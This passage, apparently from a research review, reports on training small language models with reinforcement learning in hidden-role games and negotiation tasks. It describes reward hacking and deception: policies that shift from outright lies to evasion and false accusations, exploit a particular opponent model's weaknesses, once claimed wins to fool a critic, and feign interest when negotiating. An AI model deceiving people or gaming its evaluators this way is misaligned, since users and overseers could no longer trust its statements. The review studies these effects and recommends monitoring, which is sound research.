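A game can remove the judge from the reward altogether. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen models on three games in which some players have secret roles:

- *Werewolves* is a six-player version of Werewolf, the party game from the OMAR experiments.
- In *Undercover*, everyone describes a secret word without naming it, and two players have a slightly different word from the rest.
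- In *Insider*, players look for a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then vote on which of them knew it all along.

The policy first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won, then trained with GRPO. In each game it controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, played the other team. The reward was positive for a win and negative for a loss, with a penalty for badly formatted moves. The policy played each starting arrangement of roles and seats eight times, and the results were compared so that it was not rewarded for drawing an easier role.

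In the tests the policy controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B. The new games were Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which also have hidden roles.

| Model | Wins on trained games | Wins on new games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 81.1% | 54.4% |
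| GPT-4o, for reference | 58.1% | 57.8% |

Imitation accounted for about half of the rise from 33% to 81% on the games used in training. It made almost no difference on the new games, so the rise there from 39% to 54% came from reinforcement learning.

The result on trained games is reliable. A repeat run reached 81.4%, and ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 75.0%. The 54.4% on new games is less reliable, because it is the main run's best score on those games during training. Sixty training steps later, the score had fallen to 44.7%. After the same number of steps as the main result, the repeat run scored 38.1%, no better than the untrained model. The ten lighter runs, measured at a fixed point in training, averaged 45.8%. A typical gain on new games may therefore be nearer 7 points than 16.

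Wins and losses may not give enough signal for training in every set-up. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded one player for its side's result in six social deduction games, and training was mostly unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. A side can win because of a teammate's good move or an opponent's mistake, so a win is weak evidence that any one message helped. He and colleagues trained a policy that had already learned from winning players, which may have made the signal easier to use.

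Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding smaller steps that a program can also check, such as whether the policy had identified the hidden roles and whether the vote went in its favor. With these rewards, the win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

### What the players learned to say

The villagers and other majority teams got better at working together. After the GRPO training, 82% of their votes in the trained games were against a hidden opponent, up from 63% after imitation. In the new games, the share rose from 47% to 64%. Players cited more evidence in the trained games and more often called for a vote on a named player.

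The players also copied each other. At the point of the main result, 43% of the policy's speeches nearly repeated an earlier one, compared with 19% after imitation. In one game of Werewolves, a villager reported that two players were pushing the group to target Shirley. The other villagers repeated this word for word, including Shirley, who therefore referred to herself by name. The villagers all voted for the same werewolf and went on to win, so the reward reinforced the copying along with the accurate accusation. In OMAR, the reward similarly reinforced nonsense from the winning side.

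A language-model judge's ratings for believability fell as copying increased and recovered as copying declined. These ratings were not part of the reward, so the policy had no incentive to exploit the judge.

In Zhang's experiments with the game Avalon, the Assassin hardly needed conversation to win, because it could win at the end by naming the player who was secretly Merlin. A policy trained only as the Assassin improved steadily while its messages got shorter. It learned to agree briefly during the discussion and rely on the final guess.

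### Games that reward deception

A hidden player usually has to mislead the others to win, so these rewards can reinforce deception even when the scoring is perfect. To measure this, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the policy's statements from games in which it was the hidden player. They also tested the policy outside the games on AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling.

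| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | GRPO, 180 steps | GRPO, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In games: accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| In games: states a fact it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| AI-LieDar: lies outright | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| AI-LieDar: hides or blurs the truth | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| AI-LieDar: tells the truth | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

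The policy told fewer outright lies in and outside the games. But it accused more innocent players, and in AI-LieDar it replaced outright lies with evasion. The small drop in truthful dialogues after imitation could be chance. In a game, other players can disprove a false claim about the record more easily than a suspicion. The training seems to have favoured deception that is harder to catch, and He and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts before using this training outside research.

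This also happens in games without hidden roles and in older models. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained agents to divide a set of items by negotiation, with a score that a program could calculate. Although nobody had designed them to do so, some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

### What a checked outcome protects against

The rules of Werewolves determine the winner correctly, so a policy can't win by announcing that it has won, as some policies did with the critic in SOTOPIA. But the result depends on votes by a language model, and a policy can learn that model's weaknesses much as it learns a judge's. When He and colleagues' policy played as a hidden player against Gemma-3-27B, its win rate rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after further training. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training, it won 37.5%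 both before and after the further training, so it had apparently learned what fools Gemma in particular. The majority teams' gains did carry over to Qwen, against which their win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

Judges can also be good at recognising success. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), the collection these games come from, compared a judge's SOTOPIA scores for pairs of players with the results of their games, and the two agreed in 92.5% of comparisons. However, none of those models had trained against the judge.

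A rule also has to state the right goal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to represent a user in six kinds of negotiation and scheduling. A program calculated the rewards from private preferences or price limits, and the model's average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619 out of 1, close to GPT-4.1's 0.625. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training, so it made one of GPT-4's mistakes in SOTOPIA much less often.

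But in the scheduling task, the time that the other person likes best earns a reward of 0. In one of the buying tasks, the reward is highest when the seller gets the lowest price they would accept. These rewards suit a user who wants a hard bargainer, but they don't reward the policy for keeping the other side willing to deal with it again. SOTOPIA's judge, by contrast, scores the relationship separately. The skills could also be narrow, since training on scheduling lowered the model's score in job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311.

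For many conversations, nobody knows how to write a rule that checks the outcome. Kang and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover emotional support, or relationships without a clear final outcome. They add that a workable plan isn't necessarily socially appropriate. If a user is upset about a roommate who doesn't wash the dishes, a program could check whether the two have agreed on a chore chart that fits their timetables, but not whether the user felt understood or had wanted a chart at all.
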